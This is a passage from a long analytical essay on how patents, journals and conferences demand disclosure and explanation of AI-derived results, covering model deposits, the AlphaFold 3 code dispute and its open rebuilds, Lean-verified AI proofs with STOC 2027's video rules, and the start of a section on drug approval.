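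The Chinese patent office gives two worked examples. In one, the applicant adds a known component to a face-recognition network without specifying where it goes. The office accepts this because the component works anywhere in the network and skilled people know how to install it. In the other, the applicant claims a model that predicts cancer from routine blood tests and a photograph of the face. The office refuses this application because the applicant does not identify which of the dozens of indicators in the blood tests matter. Scientists have also not established that cancer can be detected from a face, apart from a few types such as skin cancer on the face. The applicant also provides no data showing that the model predicts cancer better than existing tests, or even better than guessing.

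The office also objects that the applicant has neither described nor proved a causal relationship between the inputs and the diagnosis. Taken literally, this requirement goes further than US or European law, and few medical models could meet it. But the applicant in the example used an implausible input and provided no test results. An applicant with good results on thousands of patients might well succeed without a causal explanation, though the wording would allow an examiner to ask for one. Japan puts more weight on results. According to Sterne Kessler, its patent office concluded that applicants should include test results that validate the model.

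### What a deposited model would add

None of these offices requires an applicant to deposit a model. WIPO only raised the idea as a question, and most other proposals concern the text. Ferrero Guillén, for instance, recommends benchmark results, a standard chart for claims and peer review of patents. A deposit could contain several different things, and they would help a reader in different ways:

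| Deposit | What a skilled person could do | What the person still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and code | Train a comparable model, or look for errors in the data | Be sure of getting the same model, since two runs can differ |
| Weights and the code to run them | Run the exact model, test it on new cases and adapt it | Rebuild it from scratch, or check what went into it |
| All of these | All of the above | Say why the model works |

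Unlike Upjohn's microbe, a network could in principle be printed, because its weights are numbers. At 1,000 to a page, 100 million weights would fill 100,000 pages, and a file of about 400 megabytes holds the same information. A deposit would therefore be a convenience for the applicant, not the only possible means of disclosure. A good training recipe may also produce an equally useful network, just as readers of Amgen's patent could make hamster cells similar to Amgen's own.

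This suggests that few applicants need to deposit weights. Anyone who patents a molecule that a network found can describe the molecule, and the prediction-method claims for halicin include training a new model. Deposits would be most useful when an applicant claims a particular trained model, or when the training is too expensive or unpredictable for others to repeat. *Lev* looks like such a case. Working code and weights would have supplied most of the 18 missing items and shown that the training had succeeded at least once.

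A deposit of suitable training data would probably also have answered the objection in *T 0161/18*, but it would not have helped Ebara. One working waste model does not show a reader how to build all the others, and the same doubt remained after *Enzo* about claims to a class of DNA. A patentee who deposited one model could reasonably expect a claim to that model and perhaps to close variants. Defining "close" would be hard, because a few more hours of training can change every weight and leave the model's answers almost the same.

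With the weights, outsiders could measure things the applicant had not reported, such as whether a cancer model works equally well for men and women. They could also look for an explanation of the model's answers later, which a written summary does not allow. A scientist who orders NRRL 2940 today can sequence its genome and look for the genes that make the antibiotic, which nobody could have done in 1961. In the United States, however, a person could lawfully obtain a deposited model after grant and still infringe the patent by running it, even out of curiosity, because the research exception in *Madey* is narrow. Seymore's proposed defense for outside researchers would remove that legal obstacle.

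### The objections

Storing a trained model is cheap, since even one with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one disk. Running it can be very expensive, so perhaps only companies that already have the computers could use a deposit of the largest models. Examiners could not run many models in the time they have, but they don't grow deposited microbes either.

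Confidential data is a bigger obstacle. ARC Seibersdorf's network would have learned from patients' blood-pressure recordings, and a hospital might have no right to give those to a public collection. Describing the data, as the EPO does, avoids the problem. Depositing only the weights partly solves it, although researchers have recovered training examples from some trained models.

A public deposit could also help people misuse a model, for example one that designs toxins. Culture collections already send dangerous bacteria only to laboratories equipped to handle them, and Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's weights to academics who applied for them. Such controls work less well for software, because a recipient can copy a file perfectly and pass it on in minutes. Perhaps the depositary should not release a sufficiently dangerous model at all. But then the public would not get the disclosure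 it is owed in exchange for a patent, and it is not obvious why the owner should still get one.

Obsolete hardware looks like the easiest objection to answer. A model saved in 2026 may not run on the software of 2056, but any later computer could do its arithmetic if the depositor had written down the network's full design. The depositor could include test inputs with the correct outputs, so that people could check a rebuilt copy. *Argoudelis* also helps, since the court refused to reject a patent over a speculative future failure.

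The most serious objection is that the applicant loses its advantage. Upjohn gave its competitors a microbe, but it could have sued them for selling sparsogenin. A competitor would run a deposited model on its own servers, where the owner can't easily detect it. The competitor might also train a new model to imitate the deposited one, as in Google's application, and the new model's different weights may fall outside a narrow claim. CMS's *Brevity versus giving away the crown jewels* describes applicants' difficulty in deciding how much to disclose, and a deposit would be an extreme form of disclosure. Under the American rule, the public gets access only when the patent is granted, often years after filing, when the model may already be out of date. That delay would reduce both the harm to the applicant and the benefit to the public.

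Robinson (2022), in *Enabling Artificial Intelligence*, opposes any stricter enablement test for AI, partly because heavier disclosure raises the cost of patents and, in his view, does little for public understanding. That is a fair argument against compulsory deposits, but it is weaker against an optional system like the one for microbes, because applicants who stayed out would pay nothing extra. The applicants who joined would probably be those whose text alone could not win a patent, and the companies with the most valuable models would have the least reason to take part.

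## AlphaFold 3: a paper published without its code

No patent office asks applicants for a trained model, but many scientific journals expect authors to share the code behind a result. In May 2024 Nature waived that expectation for AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts the shapes of molecules. The resulting argument ended six months later with a partial release. By then several groups were rebuilding the system from its published description, and their work is a fairly good test of how useful that description was.

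AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules fit together in three dimensions, for example where a drug sits on a protein. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off company that uses it to look for drugs. The user enters the protein's sequence and the other molecules. The first part of the network, the trunk, compares the protein with related proteins and predicts how each pair of building blocks is likely to be arranged. The second part starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a plausible structure. For each seed, a number that fixes the random choices, the system produces five candidate structures, gives each a confidence score, and returns the highest-scoring one.

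### Six months in 2024

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described the system in Nature on May 8. The supplement contained pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps for human readers but can't be run. The researchers did not publish the program or its weights. Anyone who wanted a prediction had to use DeepMind's web server, which was for non-commercial work only, handled a limited range of small molecules and allowed ten predictions a day.

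Within days of publication, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues objected to the missing code in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* that the journal sometimes accepts that authors can't share code openly. She said that biosecurity is one of the factors its editors consider, and that in such cases they ask for a substitute such as pseudocode. The editors defended the decision again later that month in an editorial, Nature's *AlphaFold3* (2024), arguing that journals should work with companies because companies pay for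 most of the world's research and leave much of it unpublished.

DeepMind had promised to release the code within half a year, and it did so on November 11. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, an extract from Nature's news report, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and only on request. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that approval took two or three days. On November 27 Nature published an *Addendum* (2024) by Abramson, Adler and colleagues that linked to the inference code, which runs a trained model. DeepMind did not release the training code.

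### Commercial interest and biosecurity

DeepMind said that the server struck a balance between giving researchers access and protecting its commercial interests. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company receiving the prestige of a journal article for results that nobody else could reproduce. They thought the paper disclosed about as much as an announcement on a company website would. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* suggests that DeepMind should have posted a preprint, or just a blog post, until it was ready to release everything.

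The paper disclosed more than the comparison with a blog post suggests. It included dozens of pages of pseudocode, which companies rarely put in a product announcement, and the groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 worked from it. If Nature had insisted on code and DeepMind had walked away, the public might have learned much less. But within weeks of the protest, DeepMind agreed to release its code, which suggests that the journal could have negotiated harder before publication.

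The biosecurity argument is weaker. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), published the same day as the paper, gives DeepMind's assessment. After consulting more than 50 experts over the life of the project, the company concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not add materially to the risk from other structure-prediction tools and could be released safely. The assessment accompanied a server on which DeepMind was testing ways to screen requests, so it may not have covered a model that people could download. But biosecurity can't explain why Dunbrack, a single reviewer bound by confidentiality, did not get the code.

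The broader worry about misuse is legitimate for other models. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports that the biggest barrier to misuse is turning a digital design into a working protein, and that many researchers think open tools help defenders more than attackers. AlphaFold 3 doesn't design proteins, although designers can use it to check their work.

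### Rerunning the model

The critics wanted to be able to rerun DeepMind's model, and to rebuild it without DeepMind's help. Neither side asked the authors to explain why the model gives correct answers.

To check a model's reported results, a researcher reruns it with the same weights and inputs. The server's limit of ten predictions a day made this impractical for AlphaFold 3. One of the paper's main tests used PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, which would have taken one person 43 days even if the server had accepted every molecule. For antibodies, Abramson and colleagues ran 1,000 seeds on each of 71 complexes and kept the best-scoring structures. At one seed per prediction, that would take more than nineteen years on the server. Science Media Centre Spain adds that the server did not guarantee confidentiality, which matters to a scientist with an unpublished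 molecule.

Academics have been able to rerun the model since November 2024, but they don't always get the same structure. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran it on 60 proteins with small molecules attached, using five seeds for each. With the same weights, inputs and seeds, switching between two generations of Google's AI chips changed the top-ranked structure in 18 percent of the 300 predictions.

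The likely cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Different chips add in different orders, and AlphaFold 3's two best candidates often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. Pazienza got five types of chip to agree on nearly every prediction by using more precise arithmetic.

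Changing the chip made a correct prediction wrong, or a wrong one correct, in under 4 percent of cases, compared with about 10 percent for changing the seed. The success rate differed between chips by up to 6.7 percentage points on the original 60 targets, but by at most 1.4 points on 72 new ones. A journal that required an identical structure would therefore reject honest authors' work. It could reasonably ask for a similar success rate and for disclosure of the seeds and the type of chip.

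### Rebuilding it from the description

To rebuild the model, a team writes its own program from the paper and trains it from scratch. Wankowicz and colleagues correctly predicted that this would take months. Abramson and colleagues used only public scientific data, chiefly the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of structures determined by experiment. They also reported the training stages, many of the settings and the cutoff date for the structures.

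The startup Chai Discovery was the first of the main groups to finish. It released *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) on September 9, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper and after what the company calls a few months of intense work. *Introducing Chai-1* reports a 77 percent success rate on PoseBusters, against 76 percent for AlphaFold 3.

A group at MIT released Boltz-1 in November. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of rebuilding AlphaFold 3. The group began by reproducing the model from the paper's supplement and trained on Protein Data Bank structures up to the same cutoff date. They added about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, an open-source project that had earlier rebuilt AlphaFold 2. Boltz-1 was trained for 68,000 steps with 128 examples in each, which took about a quarter of the computing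 used for AlphaFold 3's nearly 150,000 steps with 256 examples in each.

The MIT group also changed parts of the design. In the pseudocode, one part of the network fed the same input to two operations and added the results. Wohlwend and colleagues considered this unusual and ran the operations one after the other, so that the second could build on the first. They also changed how atoms move at each step because, in theory, a model could score perfectly in training and still produce nonsense, though the finished model barely needed this fix.

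They then tested Boltz-1, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 on 541 recent structures. Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3 did not differ significantly in predicting how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better overall, which the MIT group attributes to additional training data on RNA and DNA. About 57 percent of Boltz-1's top predictions failed at least one check of physical plausibility, such as having no overlapping atoms, compared with about 42 percent for AlphaFold 3 and 73 percent for Chai-1. A version of Boltz-1 that steers atoms away from impossible positions passed all the checks 97 percent of the time.

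CBIRT also lists ByteDance and Baidu among the companies that already had their own versions when DeepMind released its code, and mentions a more limited model from Ligo Biosciences. *Protenix*, ByteDance's technical report, followed in January 2025 and describes a full reproduction with state-of-the-art accuracy on several benchmarks, including PoseBusters. OpenFold's version was the slowest to arrive and the most complete. It included everything needed to retrain it, and OpenFold had to reconstruct a set of 13 million sequences that DeepMind had described but not shared.

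| Rebuild | Release | What others can get | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | Weights and inference code, for any use | 77% on PoseBusters, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | Weights, data and all code, for any use | Level with AlphaFold 3 on binding, slightly behind overall |
| Protenix | Report in January 2025 | Weights and training code, at first for non-commercial use | State of the art on several benchmarks |
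| OpenFold3 | Full release in March 2026 | Weights, data and all code, for any use | Competitive with AlphaFold 3 |

These figures come from the teams that built the models. More recent reviews still put AlphaFold 3 slightly ahead. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) rates it above the Boltz models at predicting structures, though the Boltz models have some features it lacks. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 docked antibodies successfully in 47.9 percent of cases on one benchmark, well ahead of its rivals.

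The description was therefore good enough for a strong team to get most of the way in four to six months. In patent terms, it came close to enabling a skilled person, but this team was unusually well equipped. Corso had helped create DiffDock, the model that predicted enterololin's target. According to Ouyang, in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*, the group had never attempted anything on this scale and had to get computing power from the US Department of Energy and a drug company, Genesis Therapeutics. Some of the necessary knowledge was not written down. In MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, Wohlwend described long nights spent learning the quirks of the Protein Data Bank, for which there are "no shortcuts".

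The remaining gap on antibodies is hard to interpret. The supplement may have left out something important, or the other teams may have trained for less time on less data. A successful rebuild is good evidence that a description is adequate, but a failed one could result from a flaw in either the description or the rebuild. Even a perfect rebuild wouldn't confirm the original model's reported scores, which people could check only by running the original.

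Outsiders may not be able to keep rebuilding such models, because AlphaFold 3's successors may not rely on public data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that only about 2 percent of the public protein structures used in training include a druglike molecule, while drug companies hold thousands more privately. Several companies are now jointly training OpenFold3 on their own structures without sharing those structures with one another. Outsiders will not be able to repeat this training, however well the companies describe their method.

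### Understanding why it works

Abramson and colleagues explain how they built AlphaFold 3 and where it fails. They don't say what it has learned about chemistry, though some of the failures give clues. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the model's input specifies which form to predict. The model still got the handedness wrong in 4.4 percent of cases on the PoseBusters benchmark, so it has evidently not learned this as a strict rule. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs bind, is open when nothing is attached and closes around a drug. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape either way.

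Later research suggests that the model relies partly on memorized training examples. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that Masters and colleagues replaced the amino acids where a small molecule binds, so that the molecule should no longer fit, but the model still tended to put it in the same place. Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of complexes unlike those in the training data, provides similar evidence. A community review of the benchmark, published by PREreview, notes that AlphaFold 3 still finds the right pocket on unfamiliar proteins, but criticizes the benchmark paper for saying little about why the model then misplaces the molecule.

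This is useful to a chemist, who should trust the model less on a new kind of protein. Outsiders found it by running the model on inputs that its developers had not reported. Such experiments are much easier with access to the weights, so requiring that others be able to rerun a model also helps people who want to understand it, even if its developers can't explain anything.

### What journals ask for, and how often it works

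GGR Newsletter (2025) quotes Nature's policy, which requires authors to make data, code and protocols available to readers "without undue qualifications". Skipper described the policy as making them available on reasonable request, a much looser requirement. The quoted rule doesn't mention weights, although AlphaFold 3's code is useless without them. An editor could count weights as data or as code, but either way it would be unclear whether DeepMind's terms comply, because scientists at drug companies can read Nature but can't obtain the weights.

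Medical researchers have more specific guidance. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers on models that predict a patient's illness or outcome, has an item on sharing code, which the original TRIPOD checklist lacked. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found that papers citing the newer checklist share code more often, but that more sharing didn't reliably come with better documentation. The reviewers conclude that requiring authors to deposit code may not be enough to make results reproducible. They are developing an extension, TRIPOD-Code, with minimum standards for the code itself.

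No good estimate exists of how often other people can reproduce AI-based biology papers. The closest evidence concerns AI research as a whole. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 56,800 publications and found that the share providing both code and data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. Its estimate that 64 percent of the 2024 papers were reproducible is based on their documentation, not on rerunning them. *Position* (2026) found that the share of papers with accessible code has recently fallen at leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, so the improvement may not be continuing.

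Actual attempts have gone worse than that estimate. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to reproduce experiments from 40 papers. For nearly half of its plans, the agent never ran a command, usually because the authors' files did not explain how. When the plan was to run a model the authors had already trained, 39 percent of attempts matched the paper and 38 percent ended in an error. For papers singled out at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, 132 of 167 plans ran but only 19 gave the reported number. The agent itself must have caused some of these failures, and a patient human expert would surely do better.

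The agent ran into a different problem with papers from Nature and Science, where 46 percent of the plans it could not carry out depended on laboratory work. Sharing code would solve only part of the problem for these papers, and most biologists would look to the laboratory work for confirmation anyway.

### What a journal can demand

If a paper reports one predicted structure, such as a drug bound in a protein's pocket, its authors can list the position of every atom, and another laboratory can check the prediction by crystallizing the protein. As with halicin, this check doesn't require the model's weights.

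Abramson and colleagues made a much larger claim, about how often AlphaFold 3 is right. A biologist with 1,000 predictions can't crystallize 1,000 proteins, so the error rate matters more than any single structure. They supplied their predictions for PoseBusters, so readers could check the scoring against known structures. But readers still had to trust that the team had kept those structures out of the training data and applied the same procedure to every protein.

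Journals could test such a claim without making the model public. Reviewers could choose proteins whose structures scientists have solved but not yet released, send the authors the sequences, and compare the predictions with the solved structures. CASP, the long-running structure prediction contest, works roughly this way, and Elofsson, in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, tested AlphaFold 3 there while it was available only through the server. A blind test keeps the company's weights private and raises few biosecurity concerns. It also works for a model trained on private data, which nobody could rebuild.

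A blind test would not let other scientists build on the work or look for failures that the reviewers hadn't thought of. For that they need the weights, and a journal could fairly require their release within a fixed time, with controlled access if there is a real danger of misuse. DeepMind seems to have found six months tolerable. If a company refuses, the editors could publish the result labeled as one that outsiders can't rerun, or decline the paper and risk losing the description of the system as well. That risk is real, since Isomorphic Labs has kept a later system unpublished.

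Journals can't require an explanation the way they can require code, because the authors may not have one. If Nature had required one, DeepMind could not have published AlphaFold 3 even with all its code, and the researchers who found that it relies on remembered examples would have had no model to study. Editors can instead require a thorough account of where the predictions fail, including tests on molecules unlike the training data. Authors can produce that by experiment, and a chemist deciding whether to trust a prediction needs it more urgently than a theory of the network.

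## Machine-checked proofs and the demand that authors explain them

Readers of the AlphaFold 3 paper had to trust its reported error rate, because at first nobody outside DeepMind could run the system freely. Mathematicians can be better off, because a program can settle whether a proof is correct if it is written in a form that a computer can check. This works even when an AI system found the proof and no person has read it. Theoretical computer scientists, who study the mathematics of algorithms, now receive many AI-found proofs. In 2026 the committee of one of their main conferences began to require authors to show that they understand their own results, which Nature had not asked of DeepMind.

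### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms.

A small example is the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For n = 3, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Call the sum S(n) and define it by two rules, S(0) = 0 and S(n + 1) = S(n) + (2n + 1). The proof that S(n) = n² for every n has four steps:

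1. For n = 0, the definition gives S(0) = 0, and 0² is also 0. Lean computes both sides and compares them.
2. Suppose S(n) = n² for some n. The definition then gives S(n + 1) = n² + 2n + 1.
3. That expression equals (n + 1)². The proof has to justify this with rules of algebra that someone has already proved in Lean, though a standard procedure usually finds them automatically.
4. The rule of induction says that a statement is true for every n if it is true for 0 and if its truth for n always implies its truth for n + 1. Lean confirms that the earlier steps supply what this rule needs.

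If the author had typed 2n + 2 in step 2, the proof would have failed there. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel, which many people have examined, but doesn't have to trust the author or even read the proof.

None of these steps shows why odd numbers should add up to squares, but a picture does. Adding a row, a column and a corner tile to a 3-by-3 square of tiles takes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 tiles, the next odd number, and makes a 4-by-4 square. A mathematician can spot this picture in the formula n² + 2n + 1 because the proof is so short. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean code for that proof has 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about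 600 days.

### Checking that the statement means what it should

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. Lean would therefore accept a proof that the numbers 2k − 1, for k from 0 to n, add up to n², because it treats the k = 0 term as 0. In ordinary arithmetic that term is −1 and the total is n² − 1. An author can also add an assumption as an extra axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so a reader can find any added ones quickly.

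People can usually do this checking because the statement is much shorter than the proof, although they also have to check the definitions it relies on and which statement Lean approved. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the conjecture that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which Lean's check doesn't cover.

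OpenAI released 372 results in October, only some of them with Lean proofs. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) marks which results in his field have Lean proofs and quotes the company's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

Human proofs can contain errors too. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about quantum computing. Aaronson records in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they retracted it after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. They would probably have found the flaw themselves if they had tried to formalize that lemma in Lean.

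### How far people have understood the new proofs

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is now a theorem, and experts understand the proof. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose output always lies between 0 and 1. If the output varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it, however many bits there are. The startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved that this influence is at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the polynomial's degree.

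Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why this matters for quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining one, and so on. When no influential bit is left, the polynomial is nearly constant and the computer can give the answer. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one on most inputs. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis worked out this consequence long before anyone proved the conjecture.

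InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) names Jim Halverson among those who checked the proof, but Halverson helped lead the project. An exposition by Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had earlier proved a special case, is better evidence that people understand the proof. Aaronson had not yet understood it in November, but said he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it.

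Experts found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI included in its October release with a Lean certificate, much harder to read. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximate method is as hard as solving the problem exactly. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the 372 results. He quoted his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward this proof for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. To get a clear version of one key claim, she had to ask OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to combine pieces from all over the paper.

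About a month later Moshkovitz was explaining the proof at a whiteboard. Aaronson reports that she had studied it with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. The proof could be explained, but OpenAI had left that work to its readers, and it took some of the best-qualified people in the world weeks.

People had much of the strategy for the Navier–Stokes results before the proofs existed. These equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced blowups in related equations under a smooth outside force. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, credits earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup* describes a method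 inspired by their work, with language models helping to get the details right. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) reports that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the need for an outside force in the Navier–Stokes equations themselves.

OpenAI had published its own computer-checked proof of Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force in September. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies seeing it. Lean can't help resolve this dispute, because a valid proof doesn't record where its ideas came from.

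People seem to have understood least about the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in the days after OpenAI released it on November 24. The conjecture held that on a many-sided shape in high dimensions, one can always get from any corner to any other along a fairly small number of edges, at most a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Huiberts had not looked at the proof when writing *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but believed it because of the Lean certificate. Kalai, who ran an online collaboration on the problem in 2010, mentions in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results.

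Huiberts could still explain the theorem's consequences. The simplex method is a standard way to find the best plan under a set of constraints. Its textbook form moves from corner to corner, so the theorem implies that this form can't always be fast. She and her colleagues had already shown that a version that slightly shifts the constraints is fast, so the shifting now provably helps. She needed only the theorem's statement to reach this conclusion, much as a chemist can use halicin without knowing why the network chose it. The construction itself is hard to picture. An AI system told her that the smallest shape the construction produces has a dimension of 10 to the power 10¹⁹, a number with about ten quintillion digits.

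### The rules for STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing, or STOC, is one of the field's leading conferences. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasoning of its 99-member program committee. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The committee worried about a flood of submissions, about more mediocre papers, and about speakers who can't answer basic questions. It adopted several rules as experiments:

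- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- The authors' names appear on their submissions, and the public can read them.
- Authors must send a video in which at least one of them explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how they used them.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20-to-30-minute video on the problem, the main ideas behind the proofs, and the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. The speaker must be visible and can't be AI-generated. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This is in tension with the committee's statement that it is evaluating the paper and not the video.

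The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, perhaps many more without new rules. In November there were 1,665 on the STOC public list. Some may have dropped out for lack of a video. If one committee member watched each 25-minute video, the total would be about 690 hours, or seven hours per member, which is a modest amount of time for a check on understanding.

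The check is easy to get around, though. An author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and reviewers can't ask questions during a recording. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand nothing. The conference also keeps the videos private, so the rest of the field learns nothing from them. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, notes that STOC had asked for videos since 2020, originally because of COVID, and that people enjoyed seeing talks without traveling. She criticizes the organizers of the 2026 conference for dropping the practice at the last moment and then posting only the first day's recordings. Publishing the 2027 videos of accepted papers would help readers as well as reviewers.

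FOCS, STOC's sister conference, is also reconsidering its purpose. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) ask the conference's members whether it should still give priority to selecting the best work, spreading understanding, or introducing young researchers to the field.

### Hiring people who can explain their theorems

A group of theory professors has proposed a similar test for job candidates. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes their advice to consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, plus any number of earlier ones, and to examine candidates' understanding of them more thoroughly than before. A department could do this with a "chalk talk" at a blackboard or a more mathematical interview.

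Fortnow thinks this is reasonable advice for departments. Other evidence about candidates is getting weaker, because AI seems to write many recommendation letters and candidates may word their AI disclosures to mislead once committees judge by them. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, points out that many European employers and funders already look at only a few papers. The examination is newer, and it is a better test than the STOC video because an interviewer can ask a question the candidate did not expect. A department also hires for future work and teaching, so it has a reason to care whether candidates understand their theorems, even if every one has a Lean certificate.

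### Why ask for an explanation of a certain result?

Mathematicians had this argument before AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and used a computer to check each one. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal balls is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. His proof also depended on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Proof-checking software later verified both results, the four-color theorem in 2005 and the Kepler conjecture in 2014.

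Appel, Haken and Hales could explain their strategies and could easily have made STOC videos about them, although people doubted their calculations. With some of the new proofs, people can be sure that every calculation is correct without being able to describe the strategy.

A proof's strategy matters because mathematicians often believed the theorem already. Aaronson says that few seriously doubted L = BPL, the claim that programs with very little memory gain almost nothing from making random choices, although a whole community was trying to prove it. Moshkovitz had never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture. Mathematicians lacked a method of proof, which they might be able to use on other problems. Moshkovitz thinks there is a lot to learn from the AI's strange construction, and that a more natural proof may exist.

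The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects to a Caltech event at which participants prompt language models to solve open problems, using $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its signatories argue that AI companies take the prestige of a new theorem and leave mathematicians to verify and explain it without pay. Lean removes much of the work of verifying proofs, but not the work of explaining them. The STOC rules shift some of that explaining back to the people who want the credit.

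The best argument against the demand is that a correct theorem is useful even if its author can't explain it, as Huiberts's reasoning about the simplex method shows. But if an author fails STOC's test and loses a place at the conference, everyone else can still use the result, because the paper was public before anyone reviewed it.

The same demand would make less sense for a molecule. Moshkovitz and her colleagues could find an explanation by studying the text of the proof, because a complete proof contains everything a reader needs to work one out. A molecule's chemical formula doesn't contain its mechanism, so researchers have to look for it in the laboratory, and for MP20 they have looked without finding a clear protein target. Rejecting their paper for this would penalize them for a hard problem in biology, whereas a theorist who can't explain a proof may not have read it. People also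 want an antibiotic mainly for what it does, while they often want a proof for its ideas.

No program can certify that a molecule works. Results in mice leave a lot of uncertainty about patients, and knowing the mechanism can reduce it. This gives scientists a reason to ask for explanations that doesn't apply to mathematicians with a Lean certificate. At an antibiotics conference, the audience could reasonably expect a speaker to explain how the team chose MP20 and which mechanisms its experiments have ruled out, but not how the molecule works, which the team is still trying to find out.

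## Drug approval when the mechanism is unknown

A company can win US approval for a drug whose mechanism of action is unknown if trials show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company may need to run more trials, however, to make up for the missing explanation. In November 2025, two leaders of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that, conversely, evidence from a few patients might be enough if the cause of the disease is known and the treatment corrects it.

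### What the law asks for

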